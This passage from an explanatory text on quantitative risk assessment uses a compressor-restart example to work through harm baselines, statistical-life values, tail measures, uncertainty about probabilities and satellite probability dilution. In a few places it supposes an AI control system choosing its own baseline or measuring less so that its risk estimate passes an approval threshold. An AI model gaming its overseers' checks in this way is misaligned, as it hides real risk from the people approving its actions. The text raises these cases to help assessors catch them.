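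Harm is also harder to assess when someone else would have done the same thing anyway. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice. Richens and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob Bob, and so conclude that Alice harmed him. But when a shooter painlessly kills a captive to spare him death by torture, they let the torturer's behaviour vary and conclude that the shooter did no harm overall. The two cases have the same causal structure but need different calculations. The formula doesn't determine which one applies, so a person has to make that moral judgement.

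For the compressor, the baseline could be a machine that stays off, a restart after purging, or the unpurged restart itself if crews usually do it that way. With the last baseline, the measured harm is zero even if the enclosure explodes, because the action and the baseline are identical. A control system that chose its own baseline could make any harm measure as zero, so the plant's operators should set the baseline in advance. The prices below use the plant before the restart as the baseline, intact and with nobody hurt. The later comparison between restarting and purging covers the income the plant loses by waiting.

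### The value of a statistical life

Damage to equipment already has a price. To put deaths on the same scale, analysts use the value of a statistical life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, in a Federal Register notice (2026), defines it as what an individual would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay 142 dollars to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent one death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life.

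Much of the evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from choices people already make. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions jobs and consumer purchases. If workers demand an extra 1,420 dollars a year for a job with an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that also implies a value of 14.2 million dollars per statistical life. This is the current figure in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises the figure with prices and real incomes, and it was 9.1 million for 2012. The compressor example uses 13 million, close to the department's 13.2 million for 2023.

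The figure comes from small risks and becomes harder to defend as the risk grows. On an average unpurged restart, the probability of a death is 0.0000455, well within the range of ordinary risks at work. For a technician standing beside the compressor while the fan is broken, it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200, and few people choose a job that carries that much risk in a single afternoon. The figure also doesn't measure what a particular person's life is worth, what a court would award the family, or what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

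Analysts usually price an injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, using a larger fraction for more severe injuries. The example uses 0.105 for a serious injury, or 1,365,000 dollars. Agencies routinely use such prices. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the American regulator of trucks and buses, prices crashes by combining the transport department's value of a statistical life with crash records and other economic costs.

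Health economists use another scale, the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life multiplied by a weight between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). Suppose a 40-year-old worker could expect 40 more healthy years. Death would mean a loss of 40 quality-adjusted years. An injury that lowers the weight to 0.9 for the rest of the worker's life would mean a loss of 4. That is a tenth of the loss from death, close to the 0.105 above. The two scales differ in how they treat age. A death at 75 may mean a loss of only eight quality-adjusted years, whereas American agencies generally use one value of a statistical life for everyone.

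### Recent changes in American practice

In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from that practice. Its guidance called for analysts to test their results with a value of about 26 million dollars for people under 18, twice the adult value. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice, it objected that the evidence came from four surveys, some of them by the same researchers, and that the value of a small cut in risk would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It also cited the public outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a "senior discount" for people over 65.

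A larger change came in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier practice had given "a false sense of precision", a claim that Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes and disputes. The EPA's administrator said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, called the change "unprecedented" and said it valued expected lives saved at zero (Carrier Management, 2026).

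The EPA is right that a single figure can hide a great deal of uncertainty, but it didn't apply the same standard to costs. In its economic analysis of the gas turbine rule (EPA 2026), the agency lacked the data to price the controls it expected on smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. When only one side of a comparison has dollar figures, the total counts the other side as zero. A range of values would have shown the uncertainty without leaving that side out.

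### The price of the restart

The restart could cause $2 million of damage through an explosion or $100,000 through a fire. A death is valued at $13 million and a serious injury at $1.365 million. Multiplying each loss by its probability from the event tree and adding the results gives the expected loss, first assuming that the worker's location is independent of the explosion and then including the ventilation fault. All the figures are illustrative.

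| Outcome | Probability, independent | Expected loss ($) | Probability, with fault | Expected loss ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion damage | 0.0006 | 1,200 | 0.0006 | 1,200 |
| Fire damage | 0.0014 | 140 | 0.0014 | 140 |
| Death | 0.000012 | 156 | 0.0000455 | 591.5 |
| Serious injury | 0.00006 | 81.9 | 0.0002275 | 310.5 |
| Total | | about 1,578 | | about 2,242 |

Property accounts for 1,340 dollars in both cases. Using the current value of 14.2 million dollars for a death, with injuries scaled to match, would raise the second total by 4%, to about 2,325 dollars. Overlooking the common cause was a much bigger error, since correcting it adds 42%. For this decision, working on the structure of the chain is therefore a better use of time than refining the value of a life.

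Both totals are too low because they leave out less serious injuries, all injuries from fires, harm outside the site, and production lost while the owner rebuilds.

### One total or separate figures

The main argument for a single total is that people put a price on safety whether or not they write it down. A manager who refuses to spend $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death has valued preventing that death at less than $10 million. Writing the price down lets others challenge it and helps direct spending. A company that spends $50 million per death prevented in one plant but refuses to spend $1 million per death prevented in another could save more lives with the same budget.

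A total doesn't show who bears the harm. At the gas plant, the owner gains from an early restart, while the technician who comes to check the fan bears most of the risk of death. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only a poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty whenever the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. The list could include every group of up to five people, which would cover a lone technician. Someone still has to choose the penalty and the margin, and neither can be taken from market prices.

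Another objection is that the people at risk may not have consented. The value of a statistical life is estimated largely from risks that people choose to take, and TU Delft's textbook lists voluntariness among the factors that shape how people perceive a risk. The technician hasn't agreed to stand beside an unpurged machine. One reply is to assign a higher cost to risks that people haven't accepted, but an owner willing to pay it could still impose the risk. It seems better to make consent a condition that the total can't override, much as the NRC doesn't let a favourable assessment excuse a breach of another regulation. A surgeon who killed a healthy passer-by for his organs to save five patients would come out ahead on a simple count of lives, but hardly anyone thinks that is enough to justify the killing.

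Money is also a poor measure of whether harm is permanent. The owner can rebuild an enclosure, but the technician's death is irreversible. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents respond to risk, varies reversibility separately from the intensity of the harm. For example, a user can restore a file from the recycle bin but cannot recall confidential information after it is published. An analyst can put a higher price on a permanent loss, but the person deciding could not tell from the price that the loss was permanent, so a statement of risk should mark irreversible outcomes.

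Some people hold that certain values can't be traded off against others. The philosopher Norcross claims that most people would judge one premature death worse than moderate headaches for any number of people. But if each harm has a fixed value and we add the values up, enough headaches will outweigh the death. People do accept some trades between headaches and deaths. If five million people each drive to a pharmacy for headache tablets, at a one in a million risk of a fatal crash, about five of them will die, and few would call the trips wrong. A strict rule that no gain can justify any risk to life would also forbid restarting the compressor after a purge, unless purging removed the risk entirely.

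Beckers and colleagues explain the pharmacy case by suggesting that people treat small, familiar probabilities as zero and exaggerate small, frightening ones. They show how to weight probabilities this way when calculating harm. This weighting may predict how people react, but it would be a bad rule for a control system. The system restarts compressors routinely, so it could come to treat a 1 in 22,000 risk of death as zero because the risk was familiar.

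The alternative is to report deaths, injuries and damage separately. For one unpurged restart, with the fault included, the report would give 0.0000455 deaths, 0.0002275 serious injuries and 1,340 dollars of damage. Correcting for the common cause nearly quadruples the first two figures and leaves the third unchanged, but the total shows only a 42% rise. Separate figures rank two actions only when one is at least as good as the other on every figure. Otherwise someone still has to weigh lives against money. It makes sense to give the separate figures first and then a total with the prices used, so that a reader who rejects those prices can substitute others. Proposals for blocking an AI system's actions often treat harm as a single yes-or-no event, which discards both the kind of harm and its size.

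### Measures of the worst losses

Even separate expected values don't distinguish many small accidents from a few disasters. For deaths, the loss curve that Kaplan and Garrick favoured takes the form of an F-N curve, with the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has an accident that kills one person once in 100 years on average, another that kills ten once in 1,000 years, and a third that kills 100 once in 10,000 years. Each contributes 0.01 expected deaths a year. The curve adds the frequencies from the largest accident downward:

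| People killed, N | Frequency of N or more deaths, per year | Limit 0.02/N | Limit 0.02/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0111 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. The first limit allows a tenth of the frequency for ten times the deaths, and the plant stays within it everywhere. The second allows only a hundredth of the frequency for ten times the deaths. The plant exceeds this limit at ten deaths, and at 100 deaths its frequency is fifty times the limit. The steeper slope builds in the same preference as Farmer's limit curve for reactors.

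For losses in money, a common measure is conditional value at risk: the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 in 1,000. It is easy to confuse with plain value at risk, which is the loss at which those worst cases begin. In the compressor example, the worst 1 in 1,000 restarts consist of all the explosions (0.0006) and some of the fires (0.0004). The group begins with fires, so the value at risk is 100,000 dollars. With the fault included, the average over the group is

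(1,200 + 591.5 + 310.5 + 0.0004 × 100,000) / 0.001 = about 2,142,000 dollars

where the first three terms are the expected losses from explosions, deaths and serious injuries.

| Loss per restart ($) | Independent steps | With ventilation fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,578 | 2,242 |
| Value at risk, worst 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1 in 1,000 | 1,478,000 | 2,142,000 |
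| Conditional value at risk, worst 1 in 10,000 | 4,379,000 | 8,659,000 |

The ventilation fault doesn't change value at risk, which doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the cut-off. It does raise conditional value at risk, and the difference grows further into the tail. At 1 in 10,000, the fault roughly doubles the figure. An owner who could survive a loss of 2 million dollars but not one of 15 million, the combined cost of an explosion and a death, has reason to look at that last row.

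The cut-off is a preference, like the slope of the regulator's line. A stricter cut-off also relies on weaker evidence. With the fault included, the worst 1 in 10,000 restarts all cause death or serious injury, so the 8.7 million figure depends on estimating injuries from the blast, the step where the published equations disagree most.

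## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Every expected loss calculated so far uses probabilities that nobody has measured. The control system estimated the probability of a flammable mixture at 0.02, but an engineer who knew the plant well might defend 0.01 or 0.05. A reader who sees only the 0.02 can't tell whether it comes from a thousand tests or from a guess.

### A distribution over the true frequency

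Kaplan and Garrick noticed that whenever analysts present a risk curve, somebody asks how confident they are in it. The question is awkward because Kaplan and Garrick already define probability as a degree of confidence. They answered it by imagining that someone takes the proposed action a huge number of times and records how often each scenario occurs. People can be unsure of this frequency, φ, as they can of any other fact. Analysts can then express their doubt as a probability distribution over φ, which Kaplan and Garrick called "probability of frequency".

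The mean of this distribution is the probability that the scenario occurs the next time someone takes the action:

P(next time) = ∫ φ × p(φ) dφ

This weights each possible frequency by its probability, the same calculation that gave the doubtful die a 1/6 chance of a six.

For a whole assessment, the method replaces the single loss curve with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. At 2 million dollars, the 90% curve gives a frequency, and the analyst is 90% confident that losses of at least 2 million dollars occur no more often than that.

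### Monte Carlo simulation, step by step

Analysts must combine their uncertainty about each step in a chain to estimate the uncertainty in its outcome. Monte Carlo simulation does this by repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain steps. Suppose the compressor's figures of 0.02 for a mixture and 0.1 for ignition are medians, so the true frequency is as likely to be above each figure as below it, and the engineer is 90% sure that each is correct to within a factor of 3 either way. The 90% range is then 0.0067 to 0.06 for the frequency of a mixture and 0.033 to 0.3 for that of ignition. The probability of an explosion given ignition is held at 0.3 for simplicity, although published figures for that step vary too.

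A common choice for this kind of doubt is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It never falls below zero, and it treats an error of a factor of 3 upward as exactly as likely as one downward. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668

The simulation then runs as follows:

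1. Draw a random number z from the standard bell curve and set the mixture frequency to 0.02 × e^(0.668z). If z is 1, the frequency is 0.039.
2. Draw another z and set the ignition frequency to 0.1 × e^(0.668z). If this z is −0.5, the frequency is 0.072.
3. Multiply along the chain: 0.039 × 0.072 × 0.3 = 0.00084.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results. The 500th and the 9,500th mark the 90% interval, the middle one is the median, and the average of them all is the mean.

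About three ignition draws in 10,000 come out above 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the program should cap them at 1. With 10,000 draws, the mean is typically off by about 1%. More draws would reduce that error but not the engineer's uncertainty about the probabilities.

For a chain this short, algebra can replace the simulation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and if the uncertainties in the frequencies are independent, the variances of the logarithms also add. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is therefore 0.668 × √2 = 0.945, and the 90% interval extends from the median of 0.0006 by a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.945) = 4.7 in each direction. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(σ²/2), which here is 0.0006 × 1.56 ≈ 0.00094.

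Independence means that the engineer's two errors are unrelated. That is doubtful if the engineer tends to be optimistic, or if both figures depend on how well the fan clears the far corner of the enclosure and nobody has checked. In the extreme case, the errors are perfectly correlated, so the simulation uses the same z in both steps, the two factors of 3 multiply to 9, and σ doubles to 1.336.

| Frequency of an explosion | Independent doubts | Fully correlated doubts |
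|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 90% interval | 0.00013 to 0.0028 | 0.00007 to 0.0054 |
| Mean | 0.00094 | 0.0015 |
| Share of the distribution below the mean | 68% | 75% |

A shared error in the estimates therefore acts much like a common cause of failure in the plant. It leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean by more than 50%.

### Why an expected loss uses the mean

If the true frequency of explosions were φ, the expected damage from an explosion would be φ × 2 million dollars. The analyst doesn't know φ, so has to average this amount over its possible values. Because the damage is proportional to φ, the average is the mean of φ times 2 million dollars. That is about 1,900 dollars if the doubts are independent and 2,900 if they are correlated, compared with 1,200 at the median of φ.

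The gap between the median and the mean can be far larger. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a fault occurs once in a million restarts, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it occurs once in a hundred. The median is one in a million, but the mean is about one in a thousand. An insurer that priced many such machines at the median would collect about a thousandth of what it paid out.

When the uncertainties about the step probabilities are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. The two uncertain steps have means of 0.025 and 0.125, so the mean of the product is 0.025 × 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.00094. An analyst who starts with means therefore gets the right expected loss without a simulation, and the cost tables for the restart are correct if 0.02 and 0.1 are means. If the uncertainties are positively correlated, the product of the means is too low.

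The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on the upper tail. Two engineers can agree on the median and the 90% interval and still disagree about the mean, because one of them thinks the top 5% stretches further. The evidence rarely settles how far it stretches. It is best to report the median, the interval and the mean together, and to say which of them was used to calculate the expected loss.

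### Averaging over a long chain

The choice of average matters more as chains get longer, and people who forecast catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about it. They often split the event into about six steps, from building a capable enough system to humans failing to contain it. Some forecasters pointed out that experts disagree widely about every step. If one repeatedly picks an expert's figure at random for each step and multiplies the figures, most of the products are very small, because a single very low figure makes the product small however high the others are. These forecasters concluded that the world is probably low-risk, and preferred to summarise the products with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.

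When the probabilities in a chain are uncertain, the choice of average can more than double the estimate. Suppose a chain has six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, independently of the others. The median and the geometric mean of the product are both about 2%, but the ordinary mean is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

Critics objected that betting odds have to follow the ordinary mean. If a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chances, a fair bet puts heads at 50%. The geometric mean gives 30% for heads and 30% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. Averaging odds instead of probabilities fixes this example, but it still doesn't give the fair price of a bet in general. Critics also objected to picking each step's figure separately, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the rest, for reasons that apply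 to all of them. If the six steps in the invented chain are all high or all low together, the product is either 53% or 0.07%, and the mean is 27%. The geometric mean is still 2%, because it doesn't depend on how the steps vary together.

The critics are right when the question is how much to spend on prevention. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool forecasts from people who have studied the same event, but it isn't the probability of an event that depends on which of several hypotheses is true. The other side is right, though, that "27%" is a poor description when the truth is either 53% or close to zero, and that someone who knows the two possibilities will first try to find out which one holds.

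### Does a probability of a probability mean anything?

Kaplan and Garrick imagine repeating the action, but any particular restart happens only once. A critic could argue that the second layer of probability then adds nothing, because the probability of an explosion in a single restart is the mean of the distribution. A narrow distribution and a wide one with the same mean justify the same bets and give the same expected loss.

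The result of the thought experiment also depends on what stays fixed between repetitions. If the fan's condition varies and the ventilation is faulty in one restart out of a hundred, the frequency of explosions is 0.0006, assuming the figures in the tree are correct. If every repetition uses the fan exactly as it is today, the frequency is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048 with a fault, or 0.0121 × 0.0333 × 0.3 = 0.00012 without one, and the analyst is 99% sure that there is no fault. The fault counts as chance variation in the first case and as lack of knowledge in the second, but the mean is 0.0006 in both. The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is therefore partly the analyst's choice, and a practical option is to treat as epistemic whatever someone could still find out before acting.

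The main reply to the critic is that the spread determines how new evidence changes an estimate, as with the balanced die and the doubtful one. Suppose one plant's estimate of 0.02 comes from 20 mixtures in 1,000 test restarts, and another plant's is a guess that deserves about as much weight as one mixture in 50 restarts.

| Probability of a mixture | Well-tested 0.02 | Guessed 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
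| Now | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After one more test, with a mixture | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| After 100 more tests, none with a mixture | 0.018 | 0.0067 |

The updates follow from Bayes' theorem, which Kaplan and Garrick wrote in this form:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here p(φ) is the distribution before the evidence E, and p(E | φ) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the true frequency is φ. Their example is a turbine that shuts down unexpectedly. General engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants supply the starting distribution, and the plant's own record updates it. This calculation requires the whole distribution, not just its mean. The spread also determines how much another test before the restart would be worth.

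A more contested reply is that the spread should affect the choice directly. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if they think red is less likely than one half, they must think black is more likely, and should prefer to bet on black there. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa answered that this preference is a mistake, because people can get an even chance from the second urn, whatever it contains, by tossing a coin to choose the colour. But this works only if they can bet on either outcome, and the owner of a compressor can't arrange to profit from an explosion.

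The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued in 1982 that a rational person should consider the quality of the information behind a probability as well as the probability itself. They imagined someone who is asked to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. She gives each player a probability of one half of winning in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet more willingly on the first. They proposed that she consider every probability distribution that is reliable enough given her information, and judge each bet by its worst expected result among them.

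An analyst can keep both layers without going that far. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, match the probability-of-frequency format to a version of expected utility theory in which the decision maker has several candidate models of chance and assigns a probability to each. The two kinds of uncertainty are described separately, and the decision maker still averages over both when choosing. On this account, the collapse argument is correct about a single bet at fixed odds with no opportunity to learn. A control system is rarely in that position, because it can test the fan first and will probably restart the compressor again.

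### Six levels of treatment

Not every decision needs a full distribution. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty. The compressor entries below use the independent doubts.

| Level | What the analyst gives | For the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard | Gas could explode in the enclosure |
| 1 | The worst case | An explosion kills a technician |
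| 2 | A plausible upper bound | An explosion frequency of up to 0.0054 |
| 3 | A best estimate | An explosion frequency of 0.0006 |
| 4 | One loss curve | 0.0031 for a loss of at least $100,000; 0.00094 for at least $2 million |
| 5 | A family of loss curves | For at least $2 million: 0.00013 (5%), 0.0006 (median), 0.0028 (95%) |

Level 0 is enough if removing the hazard costs almost nothing. However, someone can nearly always imagine a worse worst case, and a worst case gives no idea how likely the event is. Level 2 is more cautious than it seems, because the caution builds up as the figures are multiplied. The 0.0054 is the product of the upper ends of the two 90% intervals. Each true value has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper end, but the true product has only about a 1% chance of exceeding 0.0054. A longer chain of cautious figures would be even more extreme, so options with chains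 of different lengths would not be comparable.

The best estimate at level 3 leaves out the upper tail and so understates the expected loss by more than a third. Level 4 uses means, which account for the tail, and this is sufficient for a single decision based on expected loss. Level 5 is worth the extra work if the decision maker could gather more evidence, or if many actions will depend on the same uncertain figure.

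### Intervals, sets and belief functions

To draw a family of loss curves, the analyst still has to choose a probability distribution for the engineer's errors, and nobody has evidence that they are lognormal. Giving each frequency as an interval avoids that choice. If the mixture frequency lies between 0.0067 and 0.06 and the ignition frequency between 0.033 and 0.3, the explosion frequency lies between 0.00007 and 0.0054. This calculation needs no assumption about how the errors vary together, but the intervals widen quickly. Over six steps, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the interval extends a factor of 729 above and below the estimate, while independent lognormal errors give a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 15 each way. An interval also doesn't distinguish its middle from its ends, although most engineers would find the middle more believable.

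A more general method, used in imprecise probability, replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions that all fit the evidence. An analyst who has been told only that Ellsberg's second urn contains red and black balls can say that the probability of red is anywhere from 0 to 1. But if the set includes every possible distribution, it includes some that no realistic amount of evidence would shift, so the range of answers hardly narrows however many balls the analyst draws. To learn from the draws, the analyst has to exclude these distributions, which requires the kind of judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

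Belief functions leave some belief uncommitted. They assign each statement a belief, which is how much the evidence supports it, and a plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in its negation. Suppose a gas detector reads "clear" and has a 90% chance of working. If it works, there is no mixture, and if it is broken, the reading is no evidence either way. The belief in "no mixture" is 0.9, the belief in "mixture" is 0, and the plausibility of "mixture" is 0.1. An ordinary probability calculation would also use the earlier figure of 0.02, giving a probability of about 0.002 for a mixture. That result is more informative if the 0.02 is sound, but misleading if somebody made it up.

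Possibility theory is a closely related approach. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (Lawson, 2024) applies it to forecasts of winter ozone in a Utah basin and treats the possibility of an event as an upper bound on its probability. Lawson argues that forecasters can tell that a rare event is possible before they can tell that it is probable, which is useful to people with a lot to lose. However, analysts can't add possibilities across the branches of an event tree, because the possibility that at least one of two events happens is the larger of their two possibilities. Lawson also concedes that the public would need more accessible language.

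These alternatives have had limited influence on practice. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reviewed about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. They left imprecise probability and probability bounds out of their main classification because these only partly fit everyday risk management. They also distinguish ordinary epistemic uncertainty from ignorance, in which the analyst doesn't know what the outcomes are and can't even give an interval.

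### Estimates in bands

Most people who assess AI systems lack both failure records and the time to justify a probability distribution. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend that assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. They argue that historical data are scarce or absent for novel events, so a precise figure would imply more knowledge than anyone has. Assessors also document the assumptions and evidence behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

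Bands prevent false precision, and people who cannot agree on 0.0006 may agree on "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". But giving a single band can still overstate certainty. If the doubts are independent, the compressor's explosion frequency has a 68% chance of lying in that band and a 29% chance of lying in the next one up. The means for independent and correlated doubts, 0.00094 and 0.0015, are close together but fall in different bands, while 0.0001 and 0.00094, which are further apart, share one. A decision that changes at the edge of a band would then depend on a small difference in judgement.

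Multiplying bands also widens the range. If an assessor puts the probability of the mixture between 0.01 and 0.1 and that of ignition between 0.1 and 1, the product can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, which spans two bands. It is better to multiply numerical estimates along the chain and assign a band only to the result. If that result is uncertain by more than a factor of 3 either way, naming two neighbouring bands is more honest than choosing one.

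### When worse data lower the estimate

Kaplan and Garrick held that when data are insufficient, there is nothing to use but probability. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that relying on probability in this way can be dangerous. In their example, two satellites are due to pass near each other. Operators estimate both orbits from tracking data, work out how closely the satellites will pass, and calculate the probability of a collision.

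Let R be the combined radius of the two satellites, D the estimated distance at the closest approach, and S the standard deviation of the error in each direction. When S is several times larger than R, the probability of a collision is approximately

P(collision) ≈ (R² / 2S²) × e^(−D² / 2S²)

As S grows, the second factor rises towards 1, because a larger error could close the gap between the satellites. The first factor falls, because the same total probability covers a wider area and less of it lands on a target of fixed size. Beyond a certain point, the fall outweighs the rise. For a combined radius of 5 metres and an estimated distance of 25 metres:

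| Tracking error, S | Computed probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 17.5 metres | 1.5% |
| 100 metres | 0.12% |
| 800 metres | 0.002% |

Worse tracking data make the satellites appear safer without changing their paths, an effect specialists call probability dilution. The effect would make sense if the orbits themselves were random. For example, a tumbling satellite on a collision course would improve its chances by firing its thruster in a random direction, and a stronger push would improve them more.

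The calculated collision probability is highest when D = 0, meaning that the best estimate is a direct hit. If S is ten times R, that maximum is 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety even if the satellites are about to collide. Balch and colleagues write that errors of hundreds of metres are usual, so S is usually more than ten times R.

Even a low alarm threshold can miss collisions when the tracking error is large. A NASA group treated encounters with a collision probability above 0.00044 as high-risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that an alarm set at this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when the tracking error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times. For a combined radius of 5 metres, the alarm could not go off until the tracking error fell below about 170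 metres.

The false confidence theorem generalises the case. Let θ be the true value of an unknown quantity, and let a method turn data into a probability density for it. The density must be continuous and bounded, as most of those in practical use are. Then for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ such that

Pr(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

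So there is always some false statement to which the method will almost certainly assign a high probability. Because the density is bounded, the method will, with probability at least p, assign a probability of no more than α to a small enough neighbourhood around the true value. It then assigns a probability of at least 1 − α to the false statement that the true value lies outside that neighbourhood.

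The theorem proves that such statements exist, but not that they matter in practice. For most quantities, the affected statement is something like "the length is not extremely close to 2.31 metres", and no decision depends on it. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check each case. Satellites are a bad case because collisions cover only a small part of the range of possible distances, which makes "no collision" the kind of statement that gets too much confidence.

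Their remedy is a confidence region, drawn by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated uses. An operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position 99.9% of the time, and moves the satellite if the two ellipsoids overlap. If the tracking errors follow a bell curve and have no bias, the rate of collisions over many encounters stays below 0.227%. Poor data enlarge the ellipsoids, which rightly triggers more manoeuvres or more tracking. But with a tracking error of 100 metres for each satellite, each ellipsoid extends about 400 metres, so a satellite would have to dodge nearly everything that seemed likely to pass within 800 metres.

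A Bayesian can answer that the theorem addresses the wrong question. It concerns how often the data will mislead when two satellites are on a collision course, but an operator needs to know how likely a collision is given the data. If true distances are spread evenly over the region, only about 1 in 200 encounters with an estimated distance of zero and an error ten times the combined radius ends in a collision. An operator who said "99.5% safe" each time would be right about as often as claimed. On this view, poor data keep every estimated probability close to the average without making any encounter safer, whereas good data would push a few probabilities towards 1 and the rest towards zero. If a collision would be disastrous and a manoeuvre takes few resources, the correct response is to lower the threshold for manoeuvring or improve the tracking, and the probabilities can stay as they are.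 Balch and colleagues concede that inferences with good long-run properties can still be plainly counterintuitive.

The Bayesian answer is sound if the starting distribution matches the real traffic and nobody chooses the quality of the data to influence the result. The second condition could easily fail for an AI system that needs approval for its plans, because it could lower its estimate by measuring less. An assessor can test for this by asking for the highest figure the method could have produced from the available data. For example, methane burns in air only at concentrations between about 5% and 15%. If the compressor's gas sensor fails and the control system treats every concentration from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it gives the flammable range a probability of about 10%, whatever the actual concentration in the enclosure. A rule that blocks restarts only when this probability exceeds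 20% would therefore never block one while the sensor is down.

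## Risks that nobody has listed

The compressor's chain of probabilities covers one kind of accident, a fire or explosion in the enclosure. A restart could also hurt someone in a way the control system's estimate doesn't include, such as a pressure surge that bursts a pipe in the next building.

People use "unknown risk" for three different problems. The first is a listed event whose probability is unknown. The ventilation fault is in the tree, for example, but its probability of 0.01 may be wrong. The second is an unlisted risk, an event missing from the list, like the burst pipe. The third is model error, which is a mistake in the reasoning, as when the first event tree treated the worker's location as unrelated to the explosion. Model error can distort the estimate even for a listed event.

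| Problem | What can limit it | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Listed event, unknown probability | A count of trials without the event | Future trials resemble past ones |
| Event missing from the list | The share of observations whose kind has appeared only once | The same, plus a log that records every kind of event |
| Error in the reasoning | A judgement of how often similar arguments fail | This argument is about as reliable as the others |

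A risk missing from one assessment may already have been identified by someone else. The assessments for the Fukushima plants left out tsunamis, but the National Research Council records that Japan's society of civil engineers had published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants in 2002 and a draft report on a probabilistic method in 2009. An AI system should therefore search for risks that others have listed before it makes an allowance for any that remain unknown.

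### What a clean record proves

Suppose operators do something n times and no harm follows. If every trial causes harm with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% refers to the procedure, which, when used repeatedly, gives a bound at or above the true value at least 95% of the time.

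An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives an average probability of harm instead of a limit. It assumes that before the trials, every probability of harm from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n trials without harm, the probability that the next one causes harm is 1/(n + 2).

| Clean trials | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
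| 5,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| 66,000 | 0.000045 | 0.000015 |

The control system estimates the probability of an explosion at 0.0006. To support that figure by counting alone, the plant would need about 5,000 accident-free restarts. Its logs contain a thousand, which can't support a figure lower than 0.003. To support the figure for the probability of death, 0.0000455, the plant would need about 66,000 restarts without a death, which would take 180 years at one restart a day.

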